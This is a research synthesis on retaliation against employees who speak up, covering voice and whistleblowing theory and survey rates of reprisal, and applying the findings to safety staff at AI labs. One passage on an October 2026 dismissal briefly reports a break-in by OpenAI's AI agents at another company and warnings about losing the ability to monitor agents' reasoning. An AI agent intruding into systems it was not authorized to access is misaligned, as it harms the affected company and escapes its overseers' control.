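# Retaliation against employees who speak up: what organizational research finds and what it implies for safety staff at AI labs

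## What do voice, whistleblowing and retaliation mean?

Retaliation at work means harming an employee for speaking up. Management scholars and whistleblowing researchers have studied it for more than forty years. It now matters at the companies that build the most capable AI models, where some employees' whole job is to look for dangers in their employer's product. The research comes from several fields, which don't always use the same words for the same thing.

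Suppose an engineer at a company that makes industrial boilers learns that her team shipped a batch without the pressure test required by company procedure, and she tells her manager in private. This is voice, which means choosing to speak up at work with a suggestion or concern meant to change how things are done. The manager thanks her but skips the test on the next batch too. She talks to colleagues, and six of them join her in a letter asking the head of engineering to resume the tests. This is collective voice, a concern that several employees raise jointly (a petition or a walkout would also count). They get no answer, so she goes to the company's compliance office, which is internal reporting. When nothing changes, she writes to the government's safety inspectorate, which is external reporting. Scholars disagree about which of these steps made her a whistleblower.

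### Kinds of voice

In *Employee Voice and Silence*, a review that drew on 158 papers from leading journals, Morrison (2022) uses "voice" only for informal, discretionary, upward communication. "Discretionary" means that the employee could have stayed silent without failing to do her job. The definition excludes talk among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders.

Researchers classify voice by its stance towards current policy and, independently, by its content. Burris (2012), in *The risks and rewards of speaking up*, uses "challenging voice" to mean voice that questions existing policies or decisions. Supportive voice defends or builds on them. When classified by content, prohibitive voice warns of a harmful practice or risk, and promotive voice proposes an improvement. MacMillan et al. (2020) note that the recipient can take either a warning or a proposal as a challenge.

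The boiler engineer's case shows that these labels can be hard to apply. "We shipped without the test" is prohibitive voice, while "A second test rig would stop testing from holding up deliveries" is promotive voice about the same problem. She is also both supportive and challenging, because she is defending the company's written procedure and criticizing her manager's decision to ignore it. Her manager will probably notice the criticism more than the defense of the procedure.

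An employee can phrase the same ethical concern as an objection or as a suggestion. Chen and Treviño (2022), in *Promotive and Prohibitive Ethical Voice*, give the example of an employee who objects to the sale of a dangerous product. The employee can argue that the company should not harm its customers, or that it could take better care of them by selling something healthier. Chen and Treviño call both versions ethical voice because they appeal to society's standards, such as honesty or care for others. Most voice studies have looked at less contentious ideas, such as ways to cut costs or raise sales.

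### Where voice becomes whistleblowing

*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gives the usual academic definition of whistleblowing: a current or former member of an organization discloses practices they think are illegal, immoral or illegitimate, and does so to someone who may be able to stop them. The employer must control the practices, and the whistleblower must lack the authority to end them.

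Near and Miceli counted internal complaints as whistleblowing because these also challenge the organization's authority structure, though some writers at the time counted only complaints to outsiders. Near and Miceli were not sure that a report to one's own boss works differently from any other report. By their definition, the engineer was a whistleblower by the time she went to the compliance office, and arguably from her first remark.

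The word "illegitimate" in the definition is hard to interpret. Near and Miceli follow the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an act is legitimate when an organization's members and the wider society accept that the organization has the authority to do it. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, but the rule lost its legitimacy when employees stopped accepting it, whether or not it was legal. Near and Miceli classify an employee who merely wants a legitimate practice done differently as another kind of dissident rather than a whistleblower. But they concede that people inside one organization can disagree about what is legitimate, and they treat a report as whistleblowing when the person making it believes the practice is illegitimate.

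### The four decisions

Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a process with four decisions, always in the same order:

1. The observer decides whether the activity is illegal, immoral or illegitimate.
2. If it is, the observer decides whether to report it.
3. The organization decides whether to stop the activity.
4. The organization decides whether to punish the whistleblower.

The observer is more likely to answer "yes" to the first question if the evidence is clear, or if what she saw conflicts with her own values or the organization's stated ones. The boiler engineer's missing test record is very clear evidence. On the second question, the observer considers how serious the matter is, whether she knows where to complain, whether a complaint would work and whether she could find another job. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing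 Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) tested part of this with questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations. Those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if their evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing was serious.

Employees deciding whether to report wrongdoing seem to care more about whether the report will work than about whether they will face retaliation. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80% of respondents listed effectiveness as one of their two most important considerations, while about 40% listed protection from retaliation. They argue that someone who expects a report to achieve nothing never gets as far as worrying about retaliation.

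Dependence shapes both of the organization's decisions. It means how much the organization needs a practice or a person, and how hard either is to replace. If the company can't meet its delivery dates without skipping the pressure test, the model predicts that it will keep skipping the test and be more willing to punish the engineer. If she is the only person who understands the boiler's control system, the model predicts more restraint. Leaders who think a charge is frivolous are also more likely to act against whoever made it. Near and Miceli list other options besides punishment: managers may correct the problem and reward the whistleblower, buy her compliance, cut her off from colleagues and information, or attack her credibility.

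The cycle can then start again if an employee whose internal complaint fails goes outside the organization, or if one who suffers reprisal reports it as a new wrong. Near and Miceli cite case studies by Alan Westin in which most corporate whistleblowers considered themselves loyal employees. They complained internally first, were rebuffed and punished, and only then went to outsiders.

Near and Miceli offered all this as propositions to test, and acknowledged that nobody yet had statistics on how often whistleblowing happened or succeeded. The model also has an obvious weakness in that it treats "the organization" as one decision-maker. The manager whose judgment the engineer questioned can mark her down at the next review before anyone senior has heard about the boilers, and so before any decision about the wrongdoing.

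### What makes harm retaliation

Retaliation has three elements: the employee did something that the employer disliked or that a law protects, the employee suffered harm, and the act was the reason for the harm. The act and the harm usually leave traces, such as an email or a dismissal letter, but the causal link depends on whether the company would have treated the employee the same way if she had kept quiet.

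Suppose the boiler company dismisses the engineer four months after her letter to the inspectorate, citing paperwork that really was late. If the company dismissed her because of the letter, the paperwork is a pretext, a stated reason for punishment that hides the real one. An investigator would want to know whether colleagues with equally late paperwork kept their jobs, and whether anyone had complained about hers before she wrote the letter. The answers can make retaliation seem more or less likely without proving it. People who do their jobs badly sometimes raise valid concerns, and a manager can dismiss someone for both reasons.

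OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raises the same difficulty. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at another company. In posts quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Scripps News).

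Nobody disputes the harm, only its cause. The public statements don't settle the cause, because OpenAI gave no specifics and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. If his account of the conversation is right, the same messages to METR might be both the speaking up and the alleged breach. The two sides would then agree that the messages led to the dismissal but disagree about whether to call them speaking up or a breach.

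Harm can be formal or informal. Formal penalties, such as dismissal, demotion, a pay cut, a bad rating or an involuntary transfer, go through the personnel system. The main informal penalty is marginalization, in which the employee keeps the job but loses standing, information, resources or influence. For example, the engineer might stop getting invitations to design reviews. Causation is even harder to establish for marginalization than for dismissal, because a company normally states a reason for dismissing someone but doesn't have to explain why it stopped inviting someone to meetings.

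### Two groups of researchers, two kinds of outcome

Voice researchers mostly study what managers think of people who speak up and of their ideas. Burris had supervisors rate the performance of 281 restaurant managers. In his experiments, he also measured how loyal or threatening a speaker seemed and whether the person in charge would adopt the idea. Some studies examine job loss too. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, for example, looks at involuntary turnover alongside performance ratings.

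Whistleblowing researchers study people who believed they saw wrongdoing, and ask whether they reported it and what happened to them afterwards. They rely mostly on self-report data, in which employees say in surveys or interviews whether they suffered retaliation. Near and Miceli listed the weaknesses of such surveys in 1985. Respondents reconstruct events from memory, they are the only source on their own behaviour, and they have to guess at their own motives. The alternatives were no better, because case studies covered a few famous people and hardly any company would let researchers experiment on its whistleblowers.

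The two groups also cover different stages of speaking up. Employees usually raise concerns first in the work group or with a supervisor, as Chen and Treviño point out, and whistleblowing tends to be a last resort for serious problems that nobody has fixed. So a retaliation rate from a whistleblowing survey will probably overstate the danger of making one critical remark in a meeting. A lower rating in a voice study is weak evidence of what happens to employees who write to a regulator. It also doesn't by itself prove retaliation, since the manager may honestly have thought the idea was poor. As late as 2023, Chen and Treviño wrote in *The Consequences of Ethical Voice Inside the Organization* that scholars had not previously studied internal reporting together with related behaviors, such as moral objection and confronting prejudice.

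### Safety staff at AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety staff are the employees who study, test or reduce the risks of those models. Their roles vary. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, an account of departures in 2024, names William Saunders and Jan Leike of the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. It also names a governance researcher and a policy researcher.

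The concerns of safety staff at AI labs often fit badly into the research on both voice and whistleblowing. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained that safety had come second to products and that his team was short of computing power, although the company had promised it 20% of its total. Giving a research team less computing power than promised breaks no obvious law. Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing could still cover such a complaint if the employee thinks the practice immoral or illegitimate. But the company's leaders will see an ordinary decision about resources, well within their authority, and Near and Miceli treat a complaint about a legitimate decision as some other form of dissent. The early whistleblowing studies followed people whose grievances were based on a law or rule, such as federal employees and complainants in sex-discrimination cases.

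Much of the feared harm also lies in the future. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it later. Nobody can check what a model that doesn't yet exist will do the way an inspector can check whether a boiler has a test record, and experts disagree about how likely the harm is. In Near and Miceli's terms, the possible wrong is very serious and the evidence is ambiguous, so observers will be less sure and managers can more easily call the charge frivolous. Some concerns are about events that have already happened, such as the break-in that METR investigated.

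The same gap appears in law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses an American law that protects employees of government contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and warns that such a danger may be difficult to prove because the nature and timing of AI risks are so uncertain. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) reject the alternative of protecting anyone who reports a breach of the company's own rules, because a company could then reduce its exposure by adopting weaker safety policies.

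Finally, a lab may have hired its safety staff to raise risks. Morrison's definition of voice covers only discretionary remarks, so a safety researcher who reports a dangerous test result because her job requires it isn't exercising voice in the strict sense. Near and Miceli allowed for whistleblowers with such duties, such as internal auditors and ombudsmen, who must officially report certain wrongs while colleagues may quietly press them not to. They mention a Defense Department auditor who alleged that his superiors transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. Korbak wrote of his own case, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job". When speaking up is the job, an employer who dislikes what an employee said can call it a problem of performance or conduct, and may sincerely believe it. That makes the causal link harder to establish than it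 was for the boiler engineer.

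## How often does retaliation follow, and how is it measured?

Published estimates of the share of people who face retaliation after reporting wrongdoing at work range from 12% to 79%. Surveys of ordinary government staff mostly find rates between 20% and 40%, while studies of well-known whistleblowers find that a majority faced retaliation. Much of the variation comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as retaliation.

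### The main estimates

Two American organizations have repeatedly surveyed employees about retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals, surveys random samples of federal staff. Its report *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares results from 1992 and 2010. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a nonprofit association, surveys employees of businesses. Its US retaliation rates appear in two reports titled *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021 and 2024).

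Whistling While They Work, a university-led project, surveyed public servants in Australia. Queensland's anti-corruption agency, the Crime and Corruption Commission (2007), published the main result, and Victoria's agency, IBAC, summarized a second study about a decade later. *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*, from the labour research institute Fafo, gives the range that several studies found for Norway. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked up what happened to 30 people on public lists of notable whistleblowers.

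| Source | Population and year | What counted | Percentage of whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSPB | US federal staff, 2010 | An actual reprisal | Reporters whom others had identified | 21.6% |
| MSPB | US federal staff, 2010 | A reprisal or a threat of one, by management, in the past 12 months | Reporters whom others had identified | 36.2% |
| ECI, 2021 report | US business employees, 2017 | Retaliation, yes or no | People who reported misconduct | 44% |
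| ECI, 2021 report | US business employees, 2020 | Retaliation after every report or some reports | People who reported misconduct | 79% |
| ECI, 2024 report | US business employees, 2020 | Perceived retaliation, recalculated | People who reported misconduct | 66% |
| ECI, 2024 report | US business employees, 2023 | Perceived retaliation | People who reported misconduct | 49% |
| Crime and Corruption Commission | Australian public servants, published 2007 | Bad treatment by management or co-workers | Whistleblowers in a staff survey | 22% |
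| IBAC | Australia, second study | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | People who reported wrongdoing | 41% |
| IBAC | Australia, second study | Any negative repercussion | People who reported wrongdoing | 81% |
| Fafo | Norway, several studies | Sanctions | Whistleblowers | 12–25% |
| Beri and Baker | Notable whistleblowers, 1978–2020 | Retaliation described in press or academic sources | 30 cases | 57–67% |

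### One workforce, several rates

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) sent its 2010 survey to nearly 72,000 federal employees, and 58% replied. About 11% of respondents said that in the past 12 months they had personally seen, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. Of those, 35% didn't report it. Among the people who did, 42.5% said others had identified them as the source. About 400 respondents said management had punished or threatened them for a report.

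Those 400 people are about 1% of everyone who replied, but 36% of the identified reporters. Most reporters were not identified, and if none of them suffered a reprisal, the rate among all reporters would be about 15%. The 36% is a better guide for someone whose boss will know who complained. Safety staff at AI labs are often in that position, because few colleagues have seen the same test results.

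MSPB also asked about reprisal in two ways and got different answers. When identified reporters picked from a list of consequences, 21.6% chose "I received an actual reprisal". When MSPB asked whether they had experienced reprisal or the threat of it, 36.2% said yes. Threats could explain most of the gap, since 13.3% had picked a threat from the list. Another 28.6% had picked their supervisor being unhappy, so a researcher who counts that as retaliation would get a higher rate from the same people.

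On the same list, respondents could answer that nothing had happened to them. In 2010, 44% of identified reporters chose that answer, up from 37% in 1992. In a 1980 survey, the proportion was 55%, according to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

Some surveys also count people who witnessed retaliation, so several people can report the same reprisal. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* says perceived reprisal for whistleblowing in the federal government rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. These percentages apparently refer to all respondents, most of whom had reported nothing. According to Federal News Network's *Employees tell MSPB they've seen or experienced more discrimination, whistleblower retaliation*, the survey covered people who had witnessed a prohibited practice as well as those it affected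 personally. EY's *Global Integrity Report* also combines the two groups. It found that four in ten board members, but only 16% of employees, had either faced retaliation themselves or seen it happen to someone who had reported a concern.

### Did retaliation in American business really jump in 2020?

ECI's 2021 report shows the US retaliation rate rising from 13% in 2007 to 22% in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. There are several reasons to doubt that retaliation became about six times as common in thirteen years.

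ECI changed the possible answers to its retaliation question between 2017 and 2020. In 2017, respondents chose "Yes" or "No". In 2020, they could say they had experienced retaliation after every report, after some reports or never, and ECI counted the first two as yes. Someone who made five reports and got into trouble over one might have said no in 2017, but in 2020 could say it happened after some reports and be counted as a yes. ECI made a similar change to its question on whether people reported misconduct and conceded that this might account for the rise in reporting, but it offered no such caution about retaliation.

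The sample also looks unusual for a survey of employees because it includes so many executives. ECI has recruited respondents only through online panels since 2017, and 12% of its 3,320 American respondents in 2020 described themselves as top management, which covers chief executives and other senior executives. Among respondents who had reported misconduct, 92% of top managers said they suffered retaliation, compared with 45% of non-managers. Top managers also said they saw and reported more misconduct, so their answers strongly affect the overall rate. Non-managers outnumbered top managers by almost four to one in the sample, but by rough arithmetic from ECI's percentages, there were about three-quarters as many top managers as non-managers among those who reported misconduct.

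Some of the individual answers are hard to believe too. ECI found that 19% of Americans described damage to their property as a form of retaliation, the same percentage as described a poor performance review. This was in the first year of the pandemic, when 57% of respondents had begun working remotely at least some of the time. Careless answers seem at least as likely an explanation as widespread property damage.

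The pandemic may still have caused a real increase. ECI collected the data in August and September 2020. At companies with at least one organizational change, 86% of employees who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, compared with 54% at companies with none. But even 54% is higher than the overall rate in 2017, so disruption can't be the whole explanation.

ECI's 2024 report lowers the 2020 figure from 79% to 66% and gives 49% for 2023. The revision probably reflects another change of method. ECI based the rates in its 2021 report on a general question about misconduct. For *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), it used answers about 26 specific types of misconduct and warned that no comparable global figures exist from before 2020. The global rate for 2020 also dropped, from 61% in the 2021 report to 46% in the version NAVEX cites in *ECI's 2023 Global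 Business Ethics Survey reveals harsh realities about E&C programs*.

Such changes can reverse a trend. In the 2021 report, the share of American observers who reported misconduct rose from 69% in 2017 to 86% in 2020, but in the 2024 report it fell from 75% to 71% over the same years. The fall in retaliation from 66% to 49% is better evidence than the earlier jump, because ECI presents the two figures as one series. But the 2024 report has no matching retaliation rate for 2017, so it can't show whether 2020 was unusual.

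### What counts as harm

The first Whistling While They Work survey went to 23,177 Australian public servants in 118 agencies, and 7,663 replied, according to *The mistreatment of whistleblowers* (2011). Respondents marked which of about 39 kinds of wrongdoing they had seen in the past two years and chose the most serious. The researchers then asked whether they had formally reported it and whether anyone had treated them badly. This method can include whistleblowers whose cases never reached the press or the courts. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 22% said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly, which the project's leader, A J Brown, called "much lower than expected".

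The second study, *Whistling While They Work 2* (2019), also covered private companies. It found a rate of 41% for bad treatment and 81% for any negative repercussion. HRM Online reports that the repercussions included stress and isolation. The 81% isn't a rate of retaliation, because an employee can feel stress over a report even when her managers handle it well. The 41% is also hard to compare with the earlier 22%. IBAC wrote that mistreatment in the public sector appeared to have changed little in the intervening decade, which suggests that the two percentages measure different things.

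The best-known Norwegian studies are Marit Skivenes and Sissel Trygstad's *When Whistle-blowing works* (2010) and *Explaining whistle blowing processes in the Norwegian labour market* (2017), the second of which analysed a survey of 6,000 employees across sectors and industries. The Norwegian range of 12–25% includes both the first Australian figure and MSPB's figure for actual reprisals. It is far below ECI's rates for American business, but ECI's methods differ too much for that comparison to mean much. Norway has a reputation for treating whistleblowers well, and Haugen's *Smothered paradoxes swamped procedures* credits its low retaliation to the Nordic labour-market model and the Norwegian approach to whistleblowing. Norway may well be safer than other countries, but showing that would require asking the same questions in each.

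### Studies that start with known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They found clear evidence of retaliation in 17 cases and couldn't tell in three others, so they give a range of 57% (17 of 30) to 67% (20 of 30). With so few cases, chance alone could move the lower figure by about 17 percentage points either way.

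The larger problem is that people who suffered retaliation are more likely to get onto such lists than people who didn't. Suppose 500 employees report wrongdoing and 100 of them suffer retaliation, so the true rate is 20%. A researcher hears about half of those 100, perhaps because they sued or spoke to a journalist, but only 5% of the other 400, because employees whose complaints go smoothly have little reason to tell anyone. The researcher's sample then has 50 people who suffered retaliation and 20 who didn't, for an apparent rate of 71%. The error would remain even if everyone in the sample told the truth and the researcher found more people in the same way.

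The size of the error depends on how much more likely punished whistleblowers are than others to come to the researcher's notice. In the example they are ten times as likely, so the odds of retaliation rise tenfold, from 100:400 among all reporters to 50:20 in the sample. By the same calculation, a true rate of 20% would produce Beri and Baker's 57–67% if punished whistleblowers were about five to eight times as likely as others to get onto the lists. That is quite plausible, since a dismissal is often part of what makes the story newsworthy.

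Still, famous whistleblowers may really suffer more, because reporting a large scandal to outsiders may provoke harsher treatment than complaining to a supervisor. Half of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers made their first report to an outsider, and at least 83% eventually reported to one. By contrast, only 0.6% of the federal employees who saw wrongdoing in 2010 told the news media. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful, mostly famous cases, and think this explains why just 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity.

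People often cite two older lines of research for high rates of retaliation. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed whistleblowers, and the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied corporate fraud cases that had already come to light. Neither group studied a random sample of employees who raised a concern at work, so their rates also can't be used to estimate the risk for a typical employee who does.

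### People who never appear in the figures

Staff surveys also miss people who have left. Of those who described a reprisal in 2010, 8.9% said it had included being fired. MSPB called this result "odd" because the sample came from a list of current federal employees, so anyone the government had fired should have been missing unless they had returned or found another federal job. Whatever explains those answers, a survey of current staff will undercount dismissals and miss people who resigned because their position had become unbearable.

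Retaliation rates also leave out employees who keep quiet because they expect punishment. An employer's rate can be low because it treats reporters well or because everyone it would have punished stays silent. ECI's 2020 survey of ten countries found the lowest retaliation rate in Russia, at 41%, and the highest in India, at 90%. Russians were also the least likely to report the misconduct they saw (64%) and Indians the most likely (97%), so Russia's low retaliation rate doesn't show that it is the safest of the ten countries for reporting misconduct.

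A low reporting rate can have causes other than fear. In a 1983 MSPB survey cited by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, 69% of employees who knew of misconduct hadn't reported it, and the main reason they gave was that nothing would be done. Still, Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a law firm's press release on a survey it commissioned of about 1,000 Americans, reports that a third of workers feared negative consequences from reporting misconduct. That percentage measures expectations, so adding it to a count of actual retaliation would be a mistake.

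Timing also affects the count. Earlier ECI research, described in its 2023 report, found that retaliation typically begins within three weeks of an employee speaking up and can go on for a year or longer. A survey that covers the past 12 months will therefore reach some people before the worst has happened. Asking about a longer period avoids this but gives people more time to forget small slights, or to reinterpret them after a later quarrel with the boss.

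### Mistakes about the cause

In nearly all these surveys, the employee decides whether a setback was retaliation. An engineer who misses a promotion after making a complaint may blame the complaint when another candidate was better. She may also accept her manager's explanation when he did hold the complaint against her. The first mistake raises the measured rate and the second lowers it, and researchers can't tell from the survey answers alone which is more common. She may also never learn of covert retaliation, such as a lukewarm reference given over the phone.

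MSPB offered four possible explanations for the reprisals that federal employees perceived. Agencies may have punished protected whistleblowers. Managers may have explained their decisions so badly that employees assumed they were reprisals. Employees may also have defined protected disclosures more broadly than the law does, or defined retaliation more broadly. In the last two cases, the employee may be right that the boss punished her for speaking and wrong only about whether the law forbids it, so her answer may still be accurate evidence of what happens to people who speak up.

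Research that tries to explain retaliation is also prone to common-source bias. If the same person describes the wrongdoing, the workplace and the retaliation, that person's mood can affect all three answers and create a correlation between them. ECI reports, for example, that 87% of employees in weak ethical cultures observed misconduct, against 18% in strong ones, but the same respondents rated the culture and described the misconduct. An employee who has just watched her boss falsify an expense claim is unlikely to say that managers set a good example, so her two answers partly measure the same thing. The same bias can affect a correlation between retaliation and, say, how serious the reporter thought the wrongdoing was.

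### Are there better measures than asking employees?

Personnel records avoid some of these problems. A researcher could compare pay, ratings and departures before and after a report, for both the people who reported something and similar colleagues who didn't. Records also include people who were fired, whom surveys of current staff miss. But they show formal penalties better than marginalization, and they don't show whether a poor rating was honest. The researcher also needs to know who reported, which a confidential hotline is supposed to conceal, and needs access to the records from the employer, who may not want the results published.

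Government agencies count formal complaints of retaliation and how many of them have merit, but these counts cover only a small part of the problem. In MSPB's 2010 survey, 9.2% of people who perceived a reprisal or threat filed a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates such cases, and 26.4% took no action. The share who went to the Special Counsel had risen almost fivefold from 1.9% in 1992, while the perceived rate of reprisal had barely changed, from 36.9% to 36.2%. In complaint data alone, this increase in reporting could be mistaken for a large increase in retaliation.

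Upheld complaints are good evidence that retaliation occurs, but they can't show how often. The percentage of complaints that an agency upholds, sometimes called the merit rate, also depends on legal definitions and on the evidence that complainants can get. At the time of MSPB's 2011 report, courts held that an employee who reported misconduct only to the person responsible had made no protected disclosure. An engineer punished for telling her boss that he had skipped a safety test would therefore have lost her case. A rejected complaint may mean that nothing improper happened, that the employee couldn't prove it, or that the law didn't cover it.

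Asking managers as well as employees makes a study less dependent on one side's account. In the second Australian study, 42% of whistleblowers said that their organization had treated them badly. Managers and governance staff said that whistleblowers suffered harassment or direct harm to their employment in 34% of the cases they had witnessed, according to HRM Online. These figures are close enough that employees are probably not inventing most of the mistreatment. The check is only partial, because the questions were worded differently and the two groups weren't necessarily describing the same cases. *Research into Whistleblowing* also covered both sides, interviewing whistleblowers and surveying the officials who handle disclosures, but its whistleblowers had volunteered. A properly matched study would ask both sides about each report, though managers who retaliated would still have a reason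 to deny it.

Laboratory experiments are the best way to test whether speaking up causes retaliation. Researchers can assign people at random to hear a critical or a supportive comment, as Burris did, so any difference in how they treat the speaker must come from the comment. But participants usually have little at stake and won't have to work with the speaker next week, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real firm. Scenario studies, which ask people what they would do, have the further problem that people may act differently in practice. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled results from 26 samples and 18,781 people and found that the factors it examined related more strongly to people's intention to blow the whistle than to whether they actually did so. Managers' statements about how they would treat a whistleblower may be an equally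 poor guide to what they do. Experiments can show that criticism provokes punishment under certain conditions, but they can't measure how often this happens across the workforce.

Another approach makes it safer to answer a survey honestly. The economist Laura Boudreau and colleagues have used such methods to study harassment reporting. In one version, the survey software changes a random portion of "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them, so no single "yes" proves that an employee accused the boss.

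The researcher can still estimate the overall rate. Suppose, in an invented survey of 1,000 employees, that the software changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes" and the data then show 28% "yes". If $p$ is the true proportion, then $p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.28$, so $p$ is 10%. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, nearly double that of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. In a safety team of 30 people the margin would be about 20 points, so a lab could use this method across its whole staff but hardly on one team. The method also protects only employees who trust it, and it can't correct an employee's honest mistake about why someone else got a promotion.

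## Is the usual penalty dismissal or marginalization?

Employees who say they were punished for speaking up describe ostracism, harassment and poor appraisals far more often than dismissal. The most detailed breakdown comes from roughly 400 federal employees who told MSPB in 2010 that management had punished or threatened them for making a report. They could select every penalty that applied from a list that MSPB had also given employees in 1992.

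| Penalty experienced | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 48.8% | 63.5% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Denial of an award | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Denial of training | 19.0% | 39.8% |
| Denial of promotion | 18.5% | 38.9% |
| Transfer to a job with less desirable duties | 22.9% | 29.1% |
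| Demotion | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Suspension | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Reassignment to another location | 5.2% | 13.7% |
| Dismissal | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| Compulsory fitness-for-duty exam | 1.6% | 6.1% |

In 2010, shunning was about seven times as common as dismissal. Of every 100 identified reporters, 36 perceived a reprisal or threat. The percentages for each type of reprisal imply that about 23 were shunned, 18 got a poor appraisal and 3 lost their jobs.

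The survey missed most people whom agencies had fired, so the true figure for dismissal must be higher, but it would have to be much higher for dismissal to be as common as shunning. About 254 of the 400 whistleblowers reported shunning and 36 reported dismissal. For the two to be equally common, MSPB would have to have missed nearly 220 dismissed whistleblowers, none of whom had been shunned first. If the missing whistleblowers were shunned at the same rate as the rest, MSPB would have to have missed about 600, which is more than the total it found.

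The ranking is less certain for private companies. Federal employees can usually appeal against dismissal, while most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, so dismissal probably makes up a larger share of penalties at a technology company than at a federal agency. The Australian surveys don't help here, because their headline rates don't separate dismissal from other bad treatment.

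Some of the common penalties are formal. Appraisals, awards and promotions go through the personnel system, but like shunning, they depend on somebody's judgment, so a manager can withhold a good appraisal, an award or a promotion without having to prove anything. MSPB observed that the most frequent reprisals in its 1980 and 1983 surveys were the subjective ones that are hard to document. Transfers were an exception in 1983, when half of the employees who reported a reprisal said it included a transfer to a job with less desirable duties. But only 55 employees reported a reprisal, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and the proportion was much lower in 1992 and 2010.

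Managers also seem to give little warning of the subtler penalties. In 2010, 9.1% of the 400 said they had been threatened with dismissal, and about the same proportion were dismissed. The proportion threatened with shunning was also 9.1%, but 63.5% were shunned.

### Social retaliation and work retaliation

The psychologists Lilia Cortina and Vicki Magley distinguished two kinds of retaliation. Work retaliation damages the employee's job through unfair discipline, worse duties, or the denial of promotion or training. Social retaliation damages the employee's relationships through slights, ostracism and gossip. Marginalization usually involves some of both.

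Cortina and Magley used a survey that asked 1,100 employees of an American federal court system about rude treatment by co-workers and superiors. According to the University of Michigan's *Rudeness at work*, employees who objected to rudeness from someone of higher status were likely to suffer both kinds of retaliation. Objecting to someone of similar status was much safer. Employees who kept quiet escaped retaliation but reported more nervousness, sadness and minor illness. A complaint about rudeness threatens an organization less than a complaint about a dangerous product, so the study is better evidence about the effect of status than about how employers treat whistleblowers.

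The two kinds of retaliation also tend to come from different people. Park, Bjørkelo and Blenkinsopp (2018), in *External Whistleblowers' Experiences of Workplace Bullying by Superiors and Colleagues*, surveyed 72 South Koreans whose names had appeared in the media after they reported wrongdoing to outsiders. Nearly all (97%) said colleagues had ignored or excluded them, typically at least once a week, and 93% said colleagues had spread gossip about them. What superiors did had more to do with the work itself:

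- 88% of respondents described excessive monitoring.
- 86% said superiors had withheld information they needed.
- 85% had received hints that they should quit.
- 74% had lost key responsibilities or had to swap them for menial or unpleasant tasks.

An unmanageable workload was the least common complaint about superiors, at 46%, so these employers seem to have been more inclined to take work away than to add more.

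The rates are far higher than a typical employee would face. Park and colleagues note that similar surveys of ordinary workforces have found that about 10–25% of employees are bullied. Their own respondents were near the extreme of whistleblowing, since they had gone to outsiders and ended up in the news.

Colleagues seemed to follow the boss's lead. Respondents who rated bullying by superiors one point higher on a five-point frequency scale rated bullying by colleagues about 0.86 points higher. Some of that link will be common-source bias, since the same people gave both ratings. Respondents whose colleagues understood why they had spoken out reported slightly less bullying by colleagues. Support from the government or from campaign groups made no detectable difference.

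### Why famous whistleblowers more often lose their jobs

Dismissal is much more prominent in studies of well-known cases. Beri and Baker found unjust termination in 20–30% of their 30 cases and harassment in 27–37%, so harassment was still slightly more common. Counting only the cases with clear evidence, 6 of the 17 people who suffered retaliation (35%) lost their jobs, about four times the proportion in MSPB's survey.

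The selection that inflates the overall retaliation rate in samples of lawsuits and news stories also inflates the share of dismissals. Dismissed employees can sue for lost wages and no longer have a job to protect by keeping quiet. If this selection is strong enough, dismissal would look like the usual penalty even if it weren't. These samples also underreport ostracism, because press reports rarely mention it, whereas MSPB asked about it directly.

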